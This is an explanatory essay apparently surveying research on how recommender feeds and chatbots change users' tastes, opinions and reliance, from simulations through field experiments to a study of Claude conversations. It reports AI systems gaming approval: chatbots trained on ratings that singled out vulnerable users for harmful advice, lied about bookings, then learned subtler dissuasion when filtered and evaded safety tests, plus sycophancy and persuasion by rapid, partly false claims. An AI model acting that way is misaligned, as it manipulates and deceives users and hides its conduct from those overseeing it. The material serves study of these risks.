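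Not every real user would reward such answers, so the researchers repeated the drugs-and-violence experiment with only 2% of the simulated users doing so. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not call the vulnerable users gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original, because they did not involve the people it had learned to treat differently.

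The obvious remedies worked only partly. Conventional safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data, but it did improve the chatbot's results on safety tests. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. The filter had closed off one way of earning good ratings, and further training found another. That explanation is simpler than intent, although the change looks like the switch of methods that Carroll and colleagues proposed as a sign of intent.

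This was an early result with small models and no human users, though the harmful behaviour also appeared in larger models from Google's Gemma-2 family. The researchers concede that the setting in which users asked about harmful behaviour was unrealistic, because the simulated users enjoyed the harmful choice and then gave better ratings. The 2% experiment matters more because it assumes only that a few real people would reward bad advice, which is easy to believe.

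Other studies involved real people. At about the same time, a study by Wen and colleagues found that training on human ratings could teach language models to mislead their raters about factual and coding questions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes a later experiment by Sabour and colleagues, in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use. The experiment shows that such steering can work on people, but not that ordinary training would produce the hidden objectives, because the experimenters supplied them. The closest thing to a test outside the laboratory came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. The company later listed a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the likely causes. This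 episode fits the milder part of the result, sycophancy, but doesn't show whether the model singled out vulnerable people.

### Do real feeds look far enough ahead?

Many recommender systems have traditionally aimed at the user's next click or current wishes. Such a feed would show the nurse her varied clips, because what she will like next month doesn't affect its results this month. If all deployed feeds work this way, they lack the incentive Russell described, and the simulation of recommenders that optimize for the long term doesn't describe them.

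The objection is sound for systems with short horizons, but companies may not keep using them. In 2023 Carroll and colleagues reported that YouTube, Meta and other platforms seemed to be considering reinforcement learning aimed at long-term measures. Part of the original reason was to get rid of clickbait, which people click on but later find annoying. Trying to remove one kind of manipulation could therefore create an incentive for a slower kind that is harder to notice.

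A company can also bring the long-term incentive back without meaning to. Krueger and colleagues showed this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. A program that cooperates loses half a point in the current round and gains a full point in the next. A program that counts only the current round should never cooperate, and programs trained in the ordinary way almost never did. The researchers then trained many copies at once, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the programs cooperated, although each was still learning from the current round alone. Programs that happened to cooperate scored higher because they had also cooperated in earlier rounds, so the selection kept them.

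Something similar may happen when a company runs several versions of a feed and keeps the most profitable one. Even if each version is designed only to get the next click, the company can end up with the one that has changed its users most profitably. Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated news feed, where selection among 20 recommenders made readers' interests change faster and further. They had built changes in interest into the simulation, so the result shows only how much selection adds. They also tried moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made itself. This worked well in the game but not in the news feed.

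Systems that optimise over short horizons can also do damage, even without selection. In the 2022 simulation, the recommender that looked only at the next choice still moved users' tastes in the same direction, though much less. Clickbait and angry posts can be rewarded in a single step, and companies have had to deliberately lower both in their rankings. In chatbots, the harmful behaviour that Williams and colleagues found emerged in conversations of one or two exchanges. It did not increase significantly when they optimised over as many as ten, and they suspected that their training method was too unstable over longer conversations to find better strategies.

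A short horizon therefore gives some protection against a system that gradually changes people's tastes, but very little against one that exploits their existing weaknesses.

### Putting a price on changing people

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed removing any reward a feed gets for changing its users. Their method uses records of past choices to train a model of how users' tastes develop. Before a new recommender is released, the model is used to predict how it would change those tastes. The recommender's training score rewards it for how much users enjoy its items with their current tastes, how much they would have enjoyed the same items with their original tastes, and how much they would have enjoyed them with the tastes they would have developed from a feed of random items.

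In the invented example, the nurse's original tastes would have given the scandals 30 clicks in each month. Adding the clicks from her original tastes to the ordinary total gives the scandals 110 + 60 = 170 and the varied clips 100 + 100 = 200, so the feed now scores higher by leaving her tastes alone. (The random-items part would need further invented numbers.) Similarly, in the simulation, the new score led the long-sighted recommender to keep users much closer to their original tastes, and its rating by those tastes rose from −0.08 to 6.21. The researchers describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30% that a company that depends on engagement would not consider slight.

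The harder problem is choosing the baseline, the state that a system should count as unchanged. Suppose the second row of the table described beginners' French lessons instead of celebrity scandals, and the nurse found them tedious in the first month but loved them in the second. The numbers would be the same, so a penalty that protects her from the scandals would also keep her from the French lessons. The random-items baseline allows for some natural change, but watching random clips is hardly natural. If her tastes would have narrowed without the feed, the penalty would treat that narrowing as the safe outcome.

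Carroll and colleagues examined this problem in 2024 with a simple case. A system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he would hate at first and then come to want. The first exposure scores −100 by Bob's judgement at the time, and every later one scores +100. If the system scores each moment by what Bob wants at that moment, it converts him whenever there are more than two rounds. Scoring everything by his original wishes prevents this, but only if he starts out sceptical. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, under the same rule the system keeps supplying the theories indefinitely, even if he would otherwise have grown out of them. They call this "reward lock-in". A therapy chatbot that always followed a patient's initial wishes could reinforce the habits of thought he sought therapy to change.

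They compared eight rules for deciding whether a person's earlier wishes, later wishes or some mixture should count. Every rule either led to influence that seems objectionable or was so cautious that in many cases the system could do nothing. They also point out that exactly the same numbers can describe a different story in which the influence looks good. Because the mathematics alone cannot distinguish the conspiracy theories example from the French lessons example, a person has to decide which changes are acceptable.

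The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of how to do it. One practical approach is to ask users, for example, how much time they want to spend on a platform next month, and afterwards whether they approve of how their habits have changed. Their later approval isn't enough by itself, because the converted Bob would approve too, but a change that they asked for beforehand and still endorse afterwards is much harder to call manipulation. However, some users will answer that they want to spend less time on the platform, and the company loses money by respecting that answer.

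## How far feeds and chatbots change opinions

Carroll, Krueger and their colleagues tested feeds on simulated users, but real people's opinions may be harder to change. To measure the effect on real people, researchers change the feeds or chatbot conversations of a randomly chosen group, leave those of a similar group unchanged, and then compare the two groups' opinions.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

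During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, let university researchers alter the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. The changes ran from late September to late December, and the first results appeared in July 2023. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a feed that showed the newest posts first, while others kept the ordinary algorithm. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

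The newest-first feed changed much of what people saw and did. The project's own summary, NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), reports that people who kept the algorithm spent 73% more time on the platforms than an average monthly user, while people with the newest-first feed spent 37% more, or about a fifth less time than those who kept the algorithm. On Facebook, posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, though from a small base, and uncivil posts fell by 43%. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, in how far apart people were on the issues, or in affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and the other one.

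In a companion experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users, the team removed every reshared post from some people's feeds. Those people saw less than half as much political news and ended up knowing less about the news, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the popular idea that people grow more extreme because they hear mostly from their own side. For some of the 23,377 participants, Facebook lowered the ranking of posts from friends, pages and groups whose politics seemed to match the participant's own. Such posts made up 36.2% of the treated group's feeds, compared with 53.7% of unaltered feeds. The researchers measured eight attitudes after the election, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight differed between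 the groups by 0.03 standard deviations or less.

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. If a hundred people stood in a line ordered by how much they disliked the other party, a shift of 0.03 standard deviations would move the person in the middle past about one neighbour. A shift of 0.12, which Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out on each of the eight measures, would move that person past about five.

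### Why opinions hardly moved

Politics is a small part of most people's feeds, about 7% of posts for the median Facebook user. A typical person in the treated group saw 92 like-minded posts a day, compared with 143 in the control group. If 7% of the missing 51 posts were political, the treatment removed three or four political posts a day from people who could also hear about politics from television, friends and other websites. Posts from politically neutral sources filled more of the gap than posts from the other side did. Participants were also more likely than before to click on, like or share the like-minded posts they did see.

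People may also see a political post without being persuaded by it, because they already have a firm view, distrust the source, or don't read to the end. Nyhan and colleagues add that it is particularly hard to change anyone's mind in the last weeks of a bitter presidential campaign.

Another limitation of the experiments is that Meta worked closely with the academics on the design, although it could not block the results and the academics had the final say over the analysis. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, who judged the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

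Guess and colleagues also compared the newest-first feed with an unusually careful version of Facebook's algorithm, which Meta later withdrew. Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*). Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in this period. Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the newest-first one. The emergency changes may explain a considerable part of that difference, but Bagchi and colleagues cannot say how much because the timing does not match exactly.

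Even a perfect experiment of this kind would miss effects on society as a whole. Suppose feeds reward newspapers for angry headlines, and newspapers respond by writing more of them. People with altered and unaltered feeds then read the same headlines, talk to relatives angered by them and vote for the same candidates. Comparing the two groups would show no difference, even if feeds had greatly changed the country.

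Slow effects are also hard to detect. Affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over the four decades to 2020, and changing one person's feed for a few weeks can hardly show how much of that growth came from feeds. There are reasons to doubt that feeds caused most of it. The growth started long before social media existed, and the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that between 1996 and 2012 polarisation grew most among the groups least likely to be online. A longer trial during the 2024 campaign changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months and lowered an index of affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations, a statistically detectable but tiny effect.

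### Turning the algorithm on

Most people in the Meta experiments had used an algorithmic feed for years before the researchers removed it. If a feed has most of its effect early on, removing it later may undo very little. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could test this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* because X lets users choose between an algorithmic feed and a newest-first feed of the accounts they follow. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 active American users to use one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

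The 1,206 people who had been using the newest-first feed responded to the algorithm. Compared with those who stayed on the newest-first feed, the ones who switched were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime;
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable;
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

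People who switched from the newest-first feed to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Those who switched the other way showed no detectable change in their views. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarisation. In a summary published by the University of St.Gallen, the researchers suggest that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may need far longer than seven weeks to change.

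Whom people follow is part of the explanation. The researchers recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see under each setting. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the newest-first feed. News organisations supplied 11.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 26.7% in the newest-first feed, while political activists supplied a larger share in the algorithmic feed. Participants who had newly switched to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists. Those activists' posts would then appear in their newest-first feed too, so turning the algorithm off would not remove its influence.

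This result comes closer to premise 2 than anything in the Meta studies, because the feed that held people's attention better also changed some of their opinions. It doesn't by itself show manipulation, since someone may follow an activist and agree with him for good reasons. The result also depends on a fairly small group who had chosen the newest-first feed, and they may react differently from other people. The effects appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. X's owner and algorithm can both change, so the result doesn't establish a general rule about feeds.

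Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a narrower change in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, re-ordering the X feeds of 1,256 participants for ten days during the 2024 campaign, without X's help. They moved posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy up for some people and down for others, and compared both groups with people whose feeds kept the usual order. Northeastern University reported that people who saw more of these posts felt about 2 points cooler towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and people who saw fewer felt about 2 points warmer. Meta's researchers had shifted much larger amounts of material without any such effect, but most of it was not hostile. A platform that wanted to calm or anger its users would get further by targeting hostile posts than by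 changing the feed more broadly.

### A conversation persuades more than a feed

A chatbot can answer the objection a person has just raised, whereas a feed can only select from existing posts. Before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate in single conversations with voters, and published the results in Nature in 2025. Among about 2,300 Americans, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shifts among opposition voters were around 10 points.

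*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, in three experiments with 76,977 participants, to find out what makes some chatbots more persuasive than others. Extra training aimed at persuasion raised a model's effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions by as much as 27%. These increases are relative to the original effect, so a chatbot that had been moving people 10 points would move them about 15 with the most effective training. Tailoring the message to personal details and using a larger model mattered less.

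The methods that made the models more persuasive worked by getting them to produce more information. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that these methods also made the models less accurate. A company that trains a chatbot to win arguments may therefore unintentionally make it say more false things.

### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots with people who are good at persuasion. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a persuader, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or one of several leading language models. A comparison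 group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The researchers tried to make the human side strong. They held a tournament among 1,154 members of the public to find the most persuasive. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinal of a major international competition, including four world champions, let them choose the proposals, and paid them for about eight hours of research. They also hired professional canvassers, who had typically held around 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The best performers in all these groups could win up to £1,000.

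| Persuader | Number of persuaders | Average shift compared with a non-political chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI | several models | about 13 points |

In the first two experiments, no individual person had a higher estimated effect than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to people, depending on the group.

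In the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Limiting the AI to roughly human length and speed worked much better, eliminating its lead over the coached debaters. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

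The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it made more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims persuaded more. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

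This puts the AI's method on the border between honest persuasion and manipulation. It makes more than two claims a minute, some of them wrong, to someone who cannot check them, and it works partly because she cannot keep up. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less room to think of counterarguments. They had expected any such effect to make the AI's influence fade faster than the humans', but it faded no faster.

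In the fourth experiment, participants could give Save the Children any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had previously raised funds for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. A £1 study bonus is easy to give away, so the result may not carry over to a monthly donation or a vote.

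In September 2026, the researchers went back to the participants, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policy rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which could easily be zero. Even a small effect is unusual half a year after a 14-minute conversation. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift. The researchers had registered the main experiments in advance, but not this follow-up.

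### Myanmar

Average results from volunteers in peaceful countries may miss the kind of case that worries Harari most. From August 2017, Myanmar's army killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country, and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. In *Nexus*, Harari describes Facebook's role in this as an early example of an algorithm acting as an agent. Facebook's managers wanted people to spend more time on the platform, and the software found by trial and error that outrage kept them there. He argues that although people wrote the hateful posts, the algorithm decided to spread them rather than harmless ones.

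In 2018 a United Nations fact-finding mission described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hatred in Myanmar, where most users treated it as the whole internet. The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective. Later that year, Facebook acknowledged that it had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence. Amnesty International's report *The Social Atrocity* (2022) went further and blamed Facebook's ranking of posts. In one of its examples, activists gave users digital stickers to post under hateful messages as a protest, but the software counted the stickers as engagement and showed the messages to more people.

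That example fits premise 2 well. The messages could spread without anyone at Facebook wanting them to, because approval and protest counted the same toward the target. Managers chose that target and employed very few moderators who could read Burmese, so the spread can be explained without Harari's word "agent".

People dispute how much of the violence would have happened anyway. The army had driven large numbers of Rohingya into Bangladesh in 1978 and again in the early 1990s. Deadly riots broke out in 2012, when only about 1% of people in Myanmar were online. Soldiers carried out the 2017 campaign under orders, which their generals could have given without Facebook. The New York Times reported in 2018 that hundreds of military personnel had run a covert propaganda operation on Facebook, so some of the hatred would have circulated however the feed ranked posts. The UN mission asked for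 an independent study of how far posts had led to violence, but no one has produced a convincing estimate.

The feed may have done harm by making the campaign popular, or by bringing together people who were already willing to join in. A mob needs only a few hundred people, so a ranking system could help to assemble one without changing the average citizen's opinions. Experiments that compare average opinions would not detect this effect.

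### The case that people are hard to persuade

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives the most thorough argument against fears of mass persuasion in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). If people had believed whatever others told them, he argues, liars would have exploited them until listening was no longer worthwhile. People therefore evolved ways to compare a message with what they already believe, to judge who is speaking and to weigh the reasons given. Mercier calls this open vigilance. He thinks its errors more often lead people to reject something true than to accept something false.

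He applies this to the standard examples of successful propaganda, such as Nazi radio broadcasts, which increased antisemitism where it was already strong but seem to have reduced it where it had historically been weak. He also doubts that people act on many of the odd things they say they believe. In 2016 a rumour spread that a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child-abuse ring. One believer turned up with a rifle, but others left the restaurant bad reviews, an unlikely response from someone who really thought children were locked in the basement.

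Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, writing with Mercier in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), extended the argument to AI-generated text and images. They argued that the internet already contains far more falsehood than anyone reads, so producing more changes little unless more people want it. They also argued that better-made fakes add little, because crude ones already satisfy the people who want them. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* links the argument to the "minimal effects" tradition, a long line of research that found only small effects of mass media. It notes that Americans seldom share political misinformation, and cites 2016 survey data that showed no clear relation between using Facebook and holding false political beliefs.

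The sceptics are mostly right about feeds. The shifts in the feed experiments were small or undetectable, and ignoring most of what scrolls past is a fairly effective form of vigilance. Their argument is weaker when applied to conversation. Mercier would expect people to respond to arguments, and they did, which doesn't suggest gullibility. But he would also expect them to be more suspicious of false claims than of true ones, and in the 2026 experiments they were not. Vigilance depends on knowing the speaker and having time to check, but the participants had an anonymous partner who, when it was an AI, made dozens of claims in a quarter of an hour.

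Small effects could still matter if they reach enough people. A canvasser needs years to hold 10,000 conversations, while hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. However, most of those people are not discussing politics with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. The participants who sat through 14 minutes of argument had volunteered and were paid. A campaign would have to find voters willing to do the same without pay, and Hackenburg and colleagues concede that the number of people a message reaches often matters more than how persuasive it is.

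If a single conversation retains about a seventh of its effect after several months, weekly conversations could maintain or even strengthen the effect, or people could get bored and stop listening. Nobody has yet tested this. The common fear of messages tailored to a secret psychological profile has less support, since the 2025 experiments found that personal details added less to persuasion than training and instructions did. Even without such a profile, a chatbot adapts to a person by answering what she has just written.

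### From persuasion to control

Feeds and chatbots can measurably change opinions, and in text a chatbot can do so better than the most skilled people researchers have tested against it. To control a population's opinions, someone would also have to keep the change in place for years, reach people who never agreed to listen, and outdo everyone arguing the opposite. In Lin's American experiment, chatbots for both candidates won people over, so in a real campaign with equally good chatbots on each side, much of the effect would cancel out. Cheap persuasion could even help a small charity compete with a rich one.

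The effects would not cancel out if all sides depended on the same few suppliers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models can decide which positions their models will argue for and which they will refuse. Rival campaigns could then have equal access to the most persuasive models and still be unable to use them to make certain arguments. Experiments so far have tested single conversations and a few weeks or months of altered feeds, but not the effects of spending years asking the same few systems what to think.

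## How reliance on machine advice grows

A common reply to premise 3 is that people are always free to ignore a machine's advice. The nurse can drive past the turning her route planner suggests, and nobody can make her accept a chatbot's opinion about a job. Some AI safety researchers have similarly proposed making a powerful AI system safe by letting it only answer questions, so that the world changes only when a person decides to act.

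Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, objects that although a person is free to ignore advice in any single exchange, her reliance on it (the share of her decisions that follow it) can grow over many exchanges. In his example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them. A year later she can't work out the route alone, even though her goals haven't changed and she always had the right to take another road.

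### A model of growing reliance

Oberman divides the relationship between a person and an AI adviser into rounds. In each round the adviser sends a message, and the person either does what it recommends or does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance then changes according to one equation:

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t))

- ε(t) (epsilon) is her reliance in round t, from 0 if she never follows the advice to 1 if she always does.
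- δ (delta) is the share of her reliance that fades each round.
- η (eta) is how strongly the message builds reliance. It is zero for a plain answer and higher for a flattering message or one that encourages dependence.
- 1 − ε(t) is the room her reliance still has to grow.

Suppose a person follows 20% of the adviser's advice, 5% of her reliance fades each round (δ = 0.05), and the adviser sends a message with η = 0.1. Fading lowers her reliance from 0.2 to 0.19, and the message adds 0.08, a tenth of the gap between 0.2 and 1, so her reliance rises to 0.27. If the adviser sent such a message every round, her reliance would level off at η/(η + δ), or two thirds.

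The adviser optimises for the user's approval. A plain answer earns the most approval for its content, and a message that builds reliance earns c less. Reliance also raises approval, because a user who already defers to the adviser second-guesses the same answer less. Each unit of reliance adds α (alpha) to the approval in every later round. An adviser that builds reliance therefore gives up some approval now for more later, much as a shop sells cheaply at first to win regular customers.

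Whether this benefits the adviser depends on its patience, γ (gamma), which is how much the next round's approval counts compared with this round's. If γ is 0.95, approval counts for 95% as much one round later and about 90% as much two rounds later. An adviser trained on approval over a long relationship has a higher γ than one trained on single conversations.

### When building reliance pays

Consider a person who starts with no reliance. One reliance-building message costs c now and raises her reliance by η, which brings αη of extra approval in the next round. The extra approval gets smaller in each later round, because some of the reliance has faded and because later approval counts for less. Each round's gain is therefore γ(1 − δ) times the one before. Adding up the whole series gives αηγ/(1 − γ(1 − δ)), and the message pays if this is more than c. Rearranging gives the patience the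 adviser needs:

γ > c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

The threshold is low when messages that build reliance work quickly and reduce approval only slightly, and when reliance is valuable and fades slowly. An adviser below the threshold does best by always giving plain answers. If reliance fades at all, the person's initial reliance then gradually disappears.

Oberman's main example sets α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0, so the threshold is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. An adviser with a patience of 0.95 is above it. The return on a reliance-building message in the first round depends on how many rounds are left to collect it:

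| Length of the relationship | Cost of the message | Return on the message |
|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds | 0.100 | 0.097 |
| 16 rounds | 0.100 | 0.102 |
| No fixed end | 0.100 | 0.190 |

If a person's reliance resets to zero after each session, the best adviser never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does so in sessions of 16. The harm at 16 rounds is tiny, because only the first message is worth using to build reliance, and it raises reliance by one percentage point.

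The harm is much greater in a relationship with no fixed end. Each reliance-building message adds less reliance than the one before because there is less room to grow, and the return falls from 0.19 to the cost of 0.1 when reliance reaches about 0.47. By the paper's formula, an adviser with a patience of 0.95 sends 64 of these messages in a row and then gives plain answers for ever. With a patience of 0.99, it would stop only when reliance reached about 0.90. These results depend heavily on how fast people return to their own judgement. If 5% of reliance faded each round, the patience needed to start would rise to about 0.952, and the first adviser would never send such a message.

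Oberman measures what the person loses by what that person can still guarantee through her own choices, whatever the adviser says. In the example, she can do a hard task she values or an easy one she doesn't, and on her own she would always do the hard one. At a reliance of 0.47, she would do the easy task in 47% of rounds if the adviser always recommended it, so she can guarantee the hard task in only 53%. If the adviser always recommended the hard task, she would lose nothing in practice, but she could still guarantee it in only 53% of rounds. The measure therefore captures her exposure to a loss of agency, and Pettit would call that exposure domination.

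### Launch-time checks, caps and resets

Oberman shows that a regulator can't limit the agency users later lose to a chatbot by testing, before its release, how much of its advice new users follow. If they follow hardly any, no single message can change much of what they do, and the chatbot passes. But the most that one message can shift a person's behaviour is her current reliance, so the limit on each message rises as she relies on the chatbot more. A message can also build reliance while recommending exactly what she would have done anyway, such as taking her usual road home, if it adds a compliment on her sense of direction. A test that looks for changed decisions would miss this. Making the test stricter doesn't help, because the loss depends on how long the relationship lasts, which can't be measured on the first day.

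A cap is a limit on reliance that the conversation cannot raise. A hospital might require its doctors to make nine out of ten diagnoses before they see the software's answer. While the cap holds, it limits how much of her guarantee a person can lose, though the adviser still gains by building reliance up to the limit. In general, this protection can be weak, because small diversions add up and a single one can spoil everything that follows. Oberman's bound on the loss is the cap divided by (1 − γ)², where γ is the person's patience. With a patience of 0.9, a person whose adviser has a 5% influence on each step could lose up to half of what she could have achieved. With a patience of 0.95, a 5% cap guarantees nothing.

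A memory reset restarts the relationship after a fixed number of rounds. If the sessions are short enough, as with the 15 rounds in the example, this removes the incentive to build reliance. It doesn't limit how far reliance can rise within a session if the adviser's messages raise it quickly or the person already trusts the adviser at the start. The model also assumes that a reset returns the nurse's reliance to a fixed starting level, but deleting a chatbot's memory of her doesn't delete her habit of asking it. If the habit survives and training counts approval from later sessions, the incentive returns.

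Neither safeguard undoes the effects of advice that a person has already acted on. If the nurse turned down the job at the other hospital because of a chatbot, capping or resetting her reliance won't reopen the vacancy. Oberman illustrates this with a world that has a good state and a bad state, where nobody can leave the bad one. If an adviser pushes towards the bad state in every round and reliance is capped at 5%, the person has a less than 8% chance of still being in the good state after 50 rounds. He concludes that people should install such safeguards when a system is first released. Both safeguards have drawbacks, since a cap also limits helpful influence, and a chatbot that forgets its users is less useful to them.

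### What the model leaves out

The paper is a preprint, and Oberman calls the equation a caricature. He chose the figures for illustration and did not estimate them from real users, so they are not evidence that 15 exchanges with a chatbot are safe. The mathematics shows that an adviser rewarded with approval can have a reason to build reliance, and that the length of the relationship can matter as much as the adviser's design.

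The model's most questionable simplification is that reliance doesn't depend on the quality of the advice. In the driving example, the person stops checking because the directions are usually right, but in the model a plain answer builds no reliance however accurate it is. Bad advice doesn't reduce reliance either, although most people would be more careful after a route planner had misdirected them. The model also leaves out people who use advice as information. For example, a driver might infer from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead, then choose a third road.

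The model has only one adviser, so the person can't switch to a competitor. It keeps her values fixed, which excludes the influence on tastes that Carroll and colleagues studied. It keeps her skills fixed too, and Oberman acknowledges that neither a cap nor a reset would stop skills from fading with disuse. The model also doesn't cover the reliance of a whole hospital or court, which depends on competition and staffing as well as habit.

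### Signs of lost judgement in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of situational disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones. A smaller version of Claude removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. A larger version rated the rest from none to severe for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Its ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time.

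Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

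The rate varied widely with the subject of the conversation. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases, it was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and about 5% for health and for society and culture. Software development made up around 40% of all conversations, but its rate was below 1%. This pattern is consistent with the idea that the danger lies in handing over personal decisions, because programming rarely involves people's deep values.

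In the moderate and severe cases, users had mostly asked for the kind of response they got. When the chatbot distorted beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with what the user already thought, and seldom by inventing facts. Some users asked who was right in an argument and accepted the answer, or asked for the exact words of a message to a partner and said they would send them. Others relied on the chatbot in the way Oberman describes, but to a far greater degree than in his driving example. They asked whether to shower or eat first, and worried about running out of messages. About a quarter of the 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe dependency came from people who had no other support left or had rejected the support they had.

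These figures measure potential harm more than actual harm. A transcript can show that someone asked the chatbot to write a message ending her relationship, but it rarely shows whether the message expressed what she wanted. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted and acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they regretted their actions, such as the phrase "it wasn't me", in 0.018%. They consider these rates a likely lower bound, since people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot. They found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, which are the hardest to detect because a person whose judgement has changed may have no complaint.

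To look for changes over time, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Growth in conversations about personal matters explains part of the rise, but the share also rose within those subjects. New versions of Claude were released around June, but the rise took several months, so they may not be the cause. Users may also have become more willing to confide in the chatbot. Or better models may have made fewer ordinary mistakes for people to complain about, so that troubling conversations made up more of the rated set. The researchers could not tell which of these explanations was right.

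Anthropic employs two of the paper's four authors, so the company was partly studying its own product, and it used its own models as judges. Anthropic published unflattering results, which counts in its favour, but outsiders can't check the conversations. The rates may also be quite different for other chatbots. The study analysed each conversation separately, so it can't test the central claim of Oberman's model, that a person's reliance grows.

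### Why people like flattery

Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs were also rated above average, which suggests that the users had not noticed the beliefs were false. Ratings fell below average only where users had acted on the chatbot's words or judgements and showed signs of regret.

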